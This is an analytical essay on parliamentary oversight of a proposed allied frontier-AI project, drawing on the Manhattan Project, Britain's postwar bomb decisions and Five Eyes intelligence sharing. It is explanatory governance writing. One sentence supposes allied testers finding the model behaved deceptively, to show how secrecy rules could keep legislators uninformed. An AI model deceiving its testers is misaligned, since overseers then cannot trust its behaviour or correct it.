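# Democratic oversight of a multinational AI coalition's decisions

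## What an allied AI project would decide and who would answer for it

An allied AI project is one in which several governments jointly fund and direct the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies, most of them American, now build these models for themselves. Several writers propose that a small group of allied democracies build them together instead, under tight security and with private laboratories as contractors. This would go further than regulation, because the governments would own the model and choose what to do with it rather than set rules for models that others own.

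Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that several together might keep some technological independence. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours a coalition mainly because it would make it harder for one country, or one country's leader, to gain sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It also acknowledges that a coalition would bring more bureaucracy and give spies more actors to steal from.

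Forethought's definition requires several governments to sponsor the project and "meaningfully" oversee it. But oversight by governments does not guarantee oversight by the people who elect them.

### The decisions that matter

Parliaments would have no interest in most of an allied AI project's daily work, such as ordering chips, cleaning data and fixing bugs, but a few of its decisions would concern them.

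An allied AI project would decide what values and limits to give its model. Developers train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave, often called a model spec. Someone has to specify what the model will refuse to do, whose instructions take priority when users disagree, and whether it may help a government mislead its own citizens. Forethought proposes that the member governments jointly set the outer limits of the spec, including a rule against loyalty to any single country or person.

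The project would also have to decide whether to continue or pause training. Forethought thinks that the ability to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable if AI began to improve very fast. Unless someone decides to pause, training usually continues without a vote or a document for a minister to sign. Oversight that depends on either could therefore miss the choice to continue, which could be the most dangerous one the project makes.

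The project would also decide who may use the model and in what form. If outsiders send questions to a model running on the project's own computers, the project can cut them off later. But once it releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no later vote can undo the release, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running the model.

Use in war or policing deserves separate treatment because member states have different laws about both. A country whose courts would never allow a certain kind of surveillance at home could end up paying for the model an ally uses to carry it out. Forethought's draft treaty lists "major decisions" that need more than an ordinary majority, including the choice of contractor, the limits on the model spec, the timing of deployment and the release of weights. The list has no separate entry for military and police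 use, though the decision to deploy might cover some of it.

Finally, if the project succeeded, its members would have to decide how to divide profits, intellectual property and cheap access to the model, and how much of each to give to non-member countries. Legislatures normally keep close control over such decisions because they determine who gets public wealth.

### What exists in December 2026

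The nearest thing to an allied AI project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the partners will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit research laboratory with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with operations expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. If both figures describe the same funding, most of the money is private, and a parliament that wanted to stop the laboratory would have less money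 to withhold, though it could still try to withhold public computing time.

EFAI seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI initiative". *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the initiative was due to launch in late March. If EFAI did grow out of that plan, it arrived eight months late and with five more countries. Whether it is an allied AI project in the full sense depends on how much say the governments keep over its work, and on whether its models ever reach the frontier. It also leaves out the United States, which Forethought's plan puts at the centre.

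Other cooperation consists mostly of testing and promises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has a Canadian counterpart. In October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November, Britain and Norway issued a *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers computing power and defence. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, and moved in June to expand the group's AI work (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

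Larger groups of governments have signed declarations. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and raised the possibility of a new international body to supervise them. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed it.

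Texts like these are non-binding instruments, which are declarations or memoranda between governments that create no legal duty and so usually need no legislature's approval. Governments like them because they are quick and flexible. They also let ministers decide what form a partnership takes before any parliament has voted on it.

### From a voter to a vote on the board

Plans for something more ambitious than EFAI tend to put the member countries in charge. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), would give the project two independent expert boards but leave "ultimate control" with its members. Each member country would need a particular person to sit on the governing board and vote in its name. A committee can't summon a country to a hearing, so democratic oversight depends on how that person answers to voters.

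Political scientists describe the connection as a chain of delegation: the links from voters to legislature to government to officials, along which power is lent and answers are owed. Take a Dutch official on the board of an imagined allied AI project. (The Netherlands is a fair example, since it belongs to EFAI and Forethought also wants it as a founding member.) The board is about to decide whether the members' armed forces may use a new model. Power reaches the people who will act on the decision in six steps:

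1. Dutch voters elect the 150 members of the House of Representatives.
2. The House lends power to a cabinet, which stays in office only while a majority tolerates it.
3. A minister in that cabinet sends a senior official to the board with instructions on how to vote.
4. The official's vote joins the votes of the other governments, and the board decides.
5. The board passes its decision to the project's managers.
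6. The managers pass the work to a company under contract.

So the official is three steps from a voter, and the engineer who adapts the model is six. Accountability is supposed to follow the same chain back to voters. The company reports to the managers, who report to the board. The official explains the vote to the minister, the minister explains it to the House, and members of the House answer to voters at the next election.

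A long chain of delegation is not a problem in itself. Voters cannot supervise a training run, and most would not want to. Parliaments delegate power over interest rates to central bankers and power over troops to generals, both inside and outside alliances, and people mostly accept it. The people given power must still answer to those who delegated it, and an allied AI project has features that obstruct this at different points along the chain.

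The alliance weakens accountability at the fourth step. Suppose the Dutch official votes against military use and the other governments carry the motion. The House questions the minister, who truthfully replies that the Netherlands was opposed. Dutch voters have no further recourse, because the governments that carried the motion answer to electorates in other countries. If the official had voted in favour, the minister could reply that one vote among many changed nothing. The problem is awkward because both replies may be honest.

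Classification lets the official vote as before but prevents the minister from explaining the vote to the House, and the House from explaining it to voters. A minister who may not describe the model's test results cannot explain a vote that rested on them. The usual remedy is a cleared committee, a small group of legislators who may see classified material but may not share it with colleagues or voters. This partly restores the minister's accountability to the House but does little for the House's accountability to voters. A committee member who learns something alarming also has no lawful way to tell the rest of the House why it should object.

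Secrets from an ally are even harder to share with legislators. Under originator control, also called the third party rule, a government may pass on an ally's secret information only with that ally's consent. If American testers found that the model behaved deceptively, a Dutch minister might need Washington's permission before telling the cleared committee in The Hague.

Some theorists reply that citizens can at least have second-order publicity, meaning open debate and public rules about what may be kept secret, even if the secrets themselves stay hidden. The Paris declaration, whose signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, offers a small test of this idea. Citizens can ask who decides which findings are sensitive, and by what rule, without reading the sensitive findings.

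Using a private contractor weakens the board's control over how its decisions are carried out. The governments can hold the company only to what is in the contract. The company's managers decide everything else, and they answer to its owners. They also know more than the board does. To find out whether a training run is going badly, board members will mostly have to ask people whose employer profits if it continues. The board could threaten to hire another company, but Forethought's examples of suitable companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few others could do the job.

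### What a legislature can have

Talk of "parliamentary oversight" tends to run together things that a legislature can have separately.

A legislature can receive information about the project's decisions, in forms ranging from a public report to a confidential briefing for a few senior members. The timing matters as much as the content, because a briefing the day after a decision informs members but gives them little oversight of it.

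A legislature can have the power to refuse, meaning it can legally stop a decision by withholding a vote, money or ratification. How much of this power it has depends on the legal form of the deal, which governments choose. A US president needs a two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty, but may be able to conclude an executive agreement, which is also internationally binding, without one. The Dutch parliament must normally approve a treaty but normally gets no vote on a memorandum. Withholding money works best when the project needs new public funds every year and the budget names it openly.

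A parliament can also have the power to punish after a decision, by dismissing a minister, opening an inquiry, cutting the next year's budget or referring someone to prosecutors. Much of the effect comes before the decision, because ministers take more care when they expect to answer for it. Secrecy weakens this effect by making ministers less likely to expect discovery. Punishment also repairs little when a decision can't be undone, such as releasing a model's weights.

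A legislature may hold any one of these without the rest. A committee with security clearance can know everything about a project but have no power to stop it. A parliament with full control of the budget can approve a project unknowingly because the funding sits inside a larger line for defence research. The parliament has more formal power, but its veto seems of little use when it doesn't know there is a project to reject.

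People disagree about how much of this a project needs before it can claim democratic authority. Part of the dispute is over whether that authority comes from people's part in a decision (input legitimacy) or from the decision's good results (output legitimacy). The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. No set of national parliaments could meet that standard, since a frontier model would change the lives of people whose countries have no seat on the board.

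Governments have made grave decisions together behind classification before, over weapons, intelligence and submarines. Four questions make those cases comparable with one another and with an allied AI project:

- Who knew about the decision before it took effect? "The government" is rarely a good enough answer, because whole cabinets have sometimes been as ignorant as the public.
- Who could refuse? A right of refusal that would wreck an alliance may exist in law and be nearly unusable.
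- Who could check later, with access to the documents and the freedom to publish a conclusion?
- Whom could voters remove? In an alliance this will never be everyone who took part, and for the voters of a small member it may leave out all the people whose votes settled the matter.

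## The wartime atomic bomb partnership and the legislatures that were not told

Britain and the United States built the first atomic bomb together, with Canada as a junior partner. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943, and no legislature in the three countries approved them or knew of them. The partnership is probably the closest precedent for an allied AI project. A few democracies pooled their scientists to get a decisive technology before an enemy did, hired companies such as DuPont to build it, and put a small committee in charge.

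### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed

Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the five clauses in full. The two countries promised never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to give third parties information about it unless both agreed. The last promise worked much like originator control, but it seems to have concerned other countries, so neither leader needed the other's permission to inform his own legislature.

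The fourth clause let the President set the terms on which Britain could exploit the results commercially after the war. Churchill accepted this because the United States was carrying most of the cost, and he disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the President considered "fair and just". He gave up a British claim on future public wealth without Parliament knowing that the project existed.

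The fifth clause set up the governing board, the Combined Policy Committee, in Washington. It had three American members (Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant), two British members (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. The committee was to agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement's meaning. All of this was "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement contained no voting rule.

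Canada had a seat on the board but had not signed the agreement. The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) lists a letter of the same day in which Churchill sent Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, a copy for his "most secret information" and told him that Roosevelt had accepted Howe as a member of the board. The consent clause covered only the two signatories, so Canada could help run the project but had no right to refuse the use of what it produced.

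The deal's legal form kept both legislatures out. Roosevelt treated it as an executive agreement, so the Senate had no vote. British ministers made treaties under the Crown's prerogative, and the custom of showing treaties to Parliament covered only those awaiting ratification. It did not apply to this deal, which took effect on signature.

### How the money passed through Congress

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, committing the government to what became more than $2 billion of spending. At first the army used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 it needed new funds, and it hid the requests in two dull budget lines, one for army engineers and one called "Expediting Production".

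Congressional leaders helped hide the project's spending. In February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, briefed three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes the recollections of General Leslie Groves, who directed the project. Groves recalled that the House leaders approved "without reservation" and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. By his account, Rayburn would learn in advance where the army had put the money, and the three leaders would ask a few committee members not to question it.

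The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, puts the sum hidden in 1944 at $800 million. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), thinks her *Times* article contained errors and mostly repeated what historians already knew. But wartime documents support the outline of her account.

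Seven of the 531 members of Congress knew what they were funding, and they found out more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the plants. They could have refused the next year's money, but by then that would have meant abandoning unfinished plants. Groves's account of the House briefing covers finance, construction, strategy and science, but does not mention a British veto over the weapon's use.

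Other members could see that something large was going on. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who heard rumours of waste from their constituents (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The project employed 120,000 people by then. Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending had decided to visit the plant at Pasco in Washington state, but the War Department had refused. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other military funds into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project had already spent $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object.

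Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. He had some power because the House was due to debate the request that Wednesday. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson believed would satisfy him "for the time being". Patterson also suggested a tour for two senators and two representatives, whom the congressional leaders would pick for their discretion.

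Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. If that was true, the official defending the spending could not have answered their main question. According to Edmondson, Engel visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt's death and with Truman's approval. A single legislator with a vote coming up could get a table of road costs and, later, a tour, but he could not find out what the roads were for.

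### Who knew in London, and how Britain consented

The circle in Britain was about as small. Churchill relied on Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the project, and on his scientific adviser Lord Cherwell. In a telegram now in the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill told Anderson that he and Roosevelt had signed. Anderson became Chancellor of the Exchequer the following month and kept responsibility for the project, so he both sought its funding and controlled it. The War Cabinet as a body never discussed the project. Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister and leader of the Labour Party, seems to have had no part in decisions about it.

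At the Combined Policy Committee's meeting on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had replaced Dill, stated that the British government concurred in the use of the bomb against Japan (Combined Policy Committee, 1945). The committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed. The published extract of the minutes gives no target, date or number of bombs, and the members then discussed what the President should tell Stalin. Howe was the only one of the four members present who held elected office, and his country had no right of consent.

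Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue. Britain had a formal right to refuse, but the Americans had built the weapon, paid for most of it and would drop it. A refusal would probably have ended the partnership. Nobody in London wanted to refuse, so Britain never tested whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

The timing also suggests that elections are a weak check on secret decisions. Parliament had dissolved in June, and Churchill was leading a caretaker government. Britain voted on 5 July, the day after Wilson spoke. Officials announced Labour's victory on 26 July, and Attlee became prime minister, eleven days before an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima. British voters had removed Churchill without knowing that he had consented on their behalf, and his consent remained in force.

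### The case for keeping it secret

The wartime secrecy is easier to defend than it may look in hindsight. In 1943 the people running the project feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission, might be ahead. A public debate would have shown Berlin that British and American scientists thought a bomb feasible and that their governments were spending on an industrial scale. That was perhaps the most useful thing a rival programme could have learned, and even an honest budget line would have revealed it.

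A secret session of Congress might not have solved the problem, because 531 members would have had little chance of keeping a secret that seven carefully chosen members could not quite keep. Edmondson retells Rayburn's story of catching one of the seven talking to a reporter, who had apparently just learned of the hidden money. Rayburn had to appeal to the reporter's patriotism to keep it out of the paper.

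Defenders can also argue that legislators did consent, as large bodies usually consent to technical matters. Bush made this argument in a 1949 book that Pry quotes, reasoning that a small-town lawyer in Congress cannot judge physics but has learned to judge people. Members trusted their leaders, those leaders trusted Stimson, and leaders of both parties were present. Similarly, in London the Commons had knowingly voted war money in huge lump sums without asking for details.

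Groves (1945) predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb would win the war faster "with a saving in American lives and treasure". Most Americans seem to have agreed afterwards, since 85% approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll that August. One could also argue from this that a fully informed Congress would have done the same thing, but with a greater risk of failure.

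One reply is that the secrecy failed. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had stopped any substantial leak, although Soviet agents had infiltrated the project. But Germany and Japan, the enemies in that war, learned nothing that helped them. The failure does show that the people who kept Congress out were overconfident that they had also kept out spies.

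A better objection is that Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the fear of a German bomb had ended before Wilson gave Britain's consent. The need for surprise was still a reason to hide when and where the attack would come.

The defence of secrecy is weakest for the agreement itself, which contained no scientific information. On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a long account of how it had made the bomb. After that, it is hard to see how telling Congress that Britain had a veto, or telling Parliament that Churchill had signed away commercial rights, could have done military harm. Yet Congress did not learn of the veto until 1947, and Parliament not until 1954. The need to beat Germany justified hiding the weapon during the war, but it did not justify concealing for years afterwards what the two governments had promised each other.

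### A promise Congress broke without knowing of it

Roosevelt had also promised Churchill, at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it, according to a note of their talk quoted in a State Department paper. American officials later could not find their copy of the note. Someone had filed it among naval papers, apparently because "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb project, sounded related to ships.

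The War Department drafted an atomic energy bill that would have left legislators with little to do. When Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether it put Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", Groves said yes, according to the transcript in Pry. Congress preferred a bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed in August 1946. The McMahon Act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the programme and made it illegal to share the important secrets with any foreign country, including allies. British scientists who had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos lost access to that work.

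The executive branch could have warned the senators about the Quebec Agreement. State Department minutes from late 1945 show Patterson, by then Secretary of War, discussing a draft that would have replaced it. But nobody told the people drafting the Act that the agreement existed.

According to Churchill, McMahon later told him that the Act would never have passed if Congress had seen the text. McMahon may have overestimated Congress. The House members whose questions Pry reproduces were already hostile to sharing atomic secrets with anyone, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was at work. If Congress had known, it might have made an exception for Britain, or the row of 1947 might just have come a year early. Either way, Congress would have made a choice about the alliance instead of breaking the promise without knowing about it.

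The row came after two Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Foreign Relations Committee chairman Arthur Vandenberg, found out about the consent clause. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense* records a meeting with them in November 1947, when they had already known "for some time". Robert Lovett of the State Department told them he aimed to scrap the clause and to get most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium shipped to Canada for stockpiling or possible American use. Vandenberg was satisfied with the plan, but said that if Lovett failed he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which was close to bankruptcy and needed the Marshall Plan.

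On 7 January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement short of a treaty, which ended the British right of consent. For American voters this was fairly effective oversight. Two senators learned that a foreign government could veto an American military decision, and they used Congress's control of money to end that veto. British voters lost a veto that neither they nor their Parliament knew Britain had. That July, American B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, began to arrive at British airfields.

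Churchill read the agreement to the Commons on 5 April 1954, largely to blame Attlee's government for losing the right of consent. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) shows that the government also published the text in 1954. The agreement had ended six years earlier, so Parliament could no longer reject it.

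### A British bomb decided by six ministers

Attlee did not criticise others' secrecy while he was in office, because he practised it himself. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he set up a small group of ministers code-named Gen 75, which he called the "Atom Bomb Committee". It approved reactors and other plant that could be used to make a weapon, but did not formally decide to build one. In October 1946 the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, objected to the cost of an enrichment plant.

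In January 1947 a new committee of six ministers, Gen 163, decided to make a bomb. Dalton, the Chancellor, was not on it, although he would have to find the money, and neither was Cripps. The full cabinet did not discuss the question. Attlee later explained that some of his colleagues were not fit to be trusted with such secrets.

Parliament learned of Britain's atomic weapons programme in May 1948, when the defence minister told a backbencher that the country was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and declined to say more. The government spread the programme's spending under other headings in its published estimates. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Labour had spent about £100 million this way. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

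None of the wartime arguments for secrecy fits the decision by Attlee's committee well. Britain was at peace, both allies knew that it had the necessary knowledge, and disclosing a decision in principle would have revealed no designs. Aftergood (2014) argues that the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programmes in the United States, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. The committee's secrecy suggests that the British government adopted similar habits, even though no ally required it to.

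### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In the United States, by contrast, the McMahon Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives and lasted until 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written when Congress was looking for ways to supervise intelligence, describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

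The committee's power came first from its access to information. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. Officials therefore had to report work in progress without being asked, whereas most committees had to know enough to ask. The committee also had about 20 staff when the law allowed an ordinary committee ten.

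The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could legislate, a power no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. Every atomic energy bill in either chamber went to it, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, committee members met to reconcile them. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit any planned exchange of restricted data with another country to the committee and wait thirty days, which gave members a chance to block it. They rarely needed to, because officials usually settled the matter with them beforehand.

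The Joint Committee was a cleared committee with the power to refuse. No legislature had a comparable committee during the war, and few have had one since.

It did much less for the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Voters and the rest of Congress had to trust the Joint Committee's eighteen members, much as earlier members of Congress had trusted the seven.

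The more serious charge is that the committee became an advocate for the agency it supervised. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal identified a "positive sense of mission" as the committee's essence, because its members wanted more nuclear power and more nuclear weapons. In the early years the committee defended the Commission against the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate sitting until dawn to protect the Commission's budget. From late 1949 it pressed a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand. Observers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

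People can reasonably disagree about some of this, since a committee that pushes an agency to do more is still controlling it. Before confirming John McCone as the Commission's chairman, the Joint Committee obtained assurances that he shared its views on how to run the agency. But a committee that has helped make a decision has a reason not to find fault with it later. The Joint Committee was well placed to stop the Commission from doing too little. Asking whether a reactor was safe, or whether the country needed another thousand warheads, would have meant questioning its own policy.

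Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, in large part to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Three years later it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among ordinary committees (U.S. Congress, 1977). The Joint Committee would be hard to recreate in full because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress may not block executive action by a vote of one chamber or committee. A successor overseeing American participation in an allied AI project could insist on information but could not have the Joint Committee's veto.

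### The 1958 agreement and its indefinite extension

Britain got its partnership back in 1958. It had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made Washington keener on sharing the work. The McMahon Act still blocked this, so this time the administration had to ask Congress to change the law. The Joint Committee handled the amendment, which allowed the closest cooperation only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain.

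The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August, after Congress had about a month to disapprove it. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". It lets the two countries exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and equipment. The technical annexes are secret, but legislators in both countries could read the main text and knew that the partnership existed. Under the Quebec Agreement, legislators had not known of the partnership or been able to read its terms.

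Most of the agreement had no end date, but the article on transferring materials and equipment did, and for decades the governments renewed it about every ten years. British backbenchers used the 2014 renewal to hold a debate, which could not bind the government. In July 2024 the two governments agreed an amendment that removed the expiry date.

Each legislature could then object to the amendment, but neither had to approve it. British ministers laid it before Parliament for 21 sitting days under a 2010 law, which lets the Commons hold up a treaty by voting against it. But ministers control most debating time, so opponents can struggle to get a vote. In Washington, the President sent the amendment to Congress for 60 days of continuous session. To stop it, both chambers would have had to pass a joint resolution. The President could veto that resolution, so in practice opponents would have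 needed two-thirds of each chamber.

Neither legislature blocked the amendment, and it came into force before the end of the year. The arrangement has broad support in both countries, so a compulsory vote would very likely have had the same result. But a ten-year limit had required ministers to bring part of the agreement back to legislators even when no one was worried about it. Legislators who want to reconsider those transfers will now have to secure the debating time and the votes themselves.

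## Five Eyes intelligence sharing and the limits of national oversight

In March 1946, five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, British and American officers agreed to keep sharing signals intelligence, which consists of intercepted communications and what analysts can learn from them. The agreement became known as UKUSA. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the British Parliament's security-cleared Intelligence and Security Committee. The five countries make up the Five Eyes alliance, which now shares every form of intelligence.

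The Five Eyes alliance has lasted eighty years, and it is probably a better guide than the wartime atomic bomb project to how an allied AI project would work day to day. The wartime partners worked towards one major decision, whereas Five Eyes agencies make many small ones about what to collect, whom to share it with and how to use it, few of which ever reach a minister.

### What the five parliaments knew

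A British colonel and an American general signed the agreement on behalf of two boards of intelligence officials. The boards promised to exchange almost everything, keep exceptions to a minimum, and tell no third party about the agreement. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006.

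GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), did not release the text of the UKUSA agreement until 24 June 2010. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the released papers run from 1940 to 1956, so readers could learn how the alliance began but not which rules its members were following in 2010.

Truman had authorised peacetime cooperation in September 1945, but it is less clear what leaders of the smaller members knew. By some accounts, no Australian prime minister heard of the agreement until 1973. That is hard to believe in full, because Australian ministers had approved their own signals agency in the 1940s, though they may have done so without seeing the agreement's terms. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984 to 1989, was the minister responsible for its signals agency. He wrote in the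 foreword to Nicky Hager's 1996 book *Secret Power* that he learned only from the book how far his country had committed itself to an integrated electronic network.

For decades, most legislators had no intelligence committee to ask questions on their behalf. The US Senate set up a permanent one in 1976, thirty years after the agreement. Australia followed in 1988, though its committee at first covered only domestic security. Britain set one up in 1994, New Zealand in 1996 and Canada in 2017. Voting on budgets also gave legislators less control than it might have. The British Parliament votes the budget of its three main agencies as a single figure, so an MP who objected to one partnership would have to vote against funding all three agencies.

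### How an ally's permission works

Five Eyes agencies share files under originator control, which British officials call the "control principle". Without the sender's permission, the receiving state may not even reveal that it has the file. The rule protects sources and prevents circular reporting. If Britain passed an American report to a third country, which then sent it to Washington without identifying its origin, American analysts might count their own report as a second source.

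The rule becomes a problem for oversight when somebody needs to check what an agency did with an ally's file. Suppose the NSA sends GCHQ a file on a man living in Leeds, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) later investigates how GCHQ treated him:

1. GCHQ stores the file on the NSA's terms.
2. The ISC asks GCHQ for everything it holds on the man. It can't ask for the American file by name, because it doesn't know that there is one.
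3. GCHQ asks the NSA for permission to show the file to the committee.
4. If the NSA agrees, the members read it in secret. They need permission again before they publish any of it.
5. If the NSA refuses, the file counts as "sensitive information" under Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013, which covers material from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. The Foreign Secretary may then withhold it from the committee on grounds of national security.

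The ISC cannot appeal, because the NSA answers to committees in Washington. Those committees could ask for the original file, but they have no right to see what GCHQ did with it and little reason to care about a man in Leeds. Each country's overseers can therefore examine only their own end of the exchange. If both agencies acted lawfully but together caused an injustice, no overseer would have all the papers needed to notice it.

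*Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015) includes the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer. In 2002 American officials detained him at a New York airport and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry found that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him, and that the Americans had very likely relied on it. But the American government declined to take part, so the inquiry could not establish how officials in Washington had reached their decision.

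Five Eyes members have a rule against using one another to get around their own laws. GCHQ told the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that no partner may ask another to do something that would be unlawful for either of them. An overseer would need to read both the request and the reply to be sure that agencies obeyed this rule.

### What the British committee found

The ISC's inquiry into international partnerships is the fullest public examination of the alliance by a parliamentary body. The committee took evidence from GCHQ, MI5, SIS (MI6), Defence Intelligence and the Foreign Secretary. It asked how the agencies choose partners, how they avoid complicity in torture, and how far Britain depends on the United States.

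In October 2020 the agency heads asked the ISC to narrow the inquiry significantly. The ISC called this an unacceptable attempt to frustrate its scrutiny and pointed out that the agencies have a legal duty to supply information. The agencies delivered the full written evidence a month later.

The Intelligence and Security Committee also asked for the secret annex to the 2019 report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who inspects the agencies' work. The Commissioner had no objection, but the annex belonged to the Prime Minister. After a long delay, the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister, sent a heavily redacted copy. It made the redactions because the committee's remit mostly excludes current operations, and it treated every operation under way in 2019 as current, even if it had since ended.

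In the most serious episode, the Foreign Secretary gave the committee incorrect evidence. He said in July 2021 that he had never authorised action carrying a real risk of torture unless a partner's assurances had reduced the risk. Written evidence later showed that he had once authorised such action without that reduction in risk. Within a single year he had also authorised three actions with a real risk of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and 22 with a real risk of other unacceptable treatment, such as poor conditions of detention. The rules allowed these authorisations, and the committee had no reason to think that he had meant to mislead it. But the officials who had accompanied him did not correct the transcript, and the committee received the figures only after it had drafted its report.

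In each of these cases, the British government, rather than an ally, obstructed the committee. Originator control may still have kept other information from the committee without the published text showing it, because the ISC had to replace many secrets in that text with asterisks.

The ISC was nonetheless satisfied overall with how the agencies manage their partnerships. It called Britain the net beneficiary of the partnership with the United States. Defence Intelligence estimated that about half of its source material came from the United States, and GCHQ's director said that an American withdrawal would affect every area of its work. The committee recommended that Britain keep enough capability of its own to survive a breakdown in that partnership.

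The report also took a long time to reach voters. The committee finished taking evidence in November 2021. By October 2022 it had completed the report and was waiting for the Prime Minister to confirm that it could publish. It published the report in December 2023. By then Britain had had two more prime ministers, and the Foreign Secretary in question had left the government.

The committee did change policy, but only through persistence. In 2014 it concluded that Britain should share responsibility for the conduct of foreign units it funds, trains and directs. SIS had argued that official guidance on detainees did not apply when one such unit in Kenya questioned a British suspect, because SIS had not known about his detention beforehand. The government accepted the committee's conclusion in 2019, in new rules that took effect in 2020.

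### A committee inside the department it oversees

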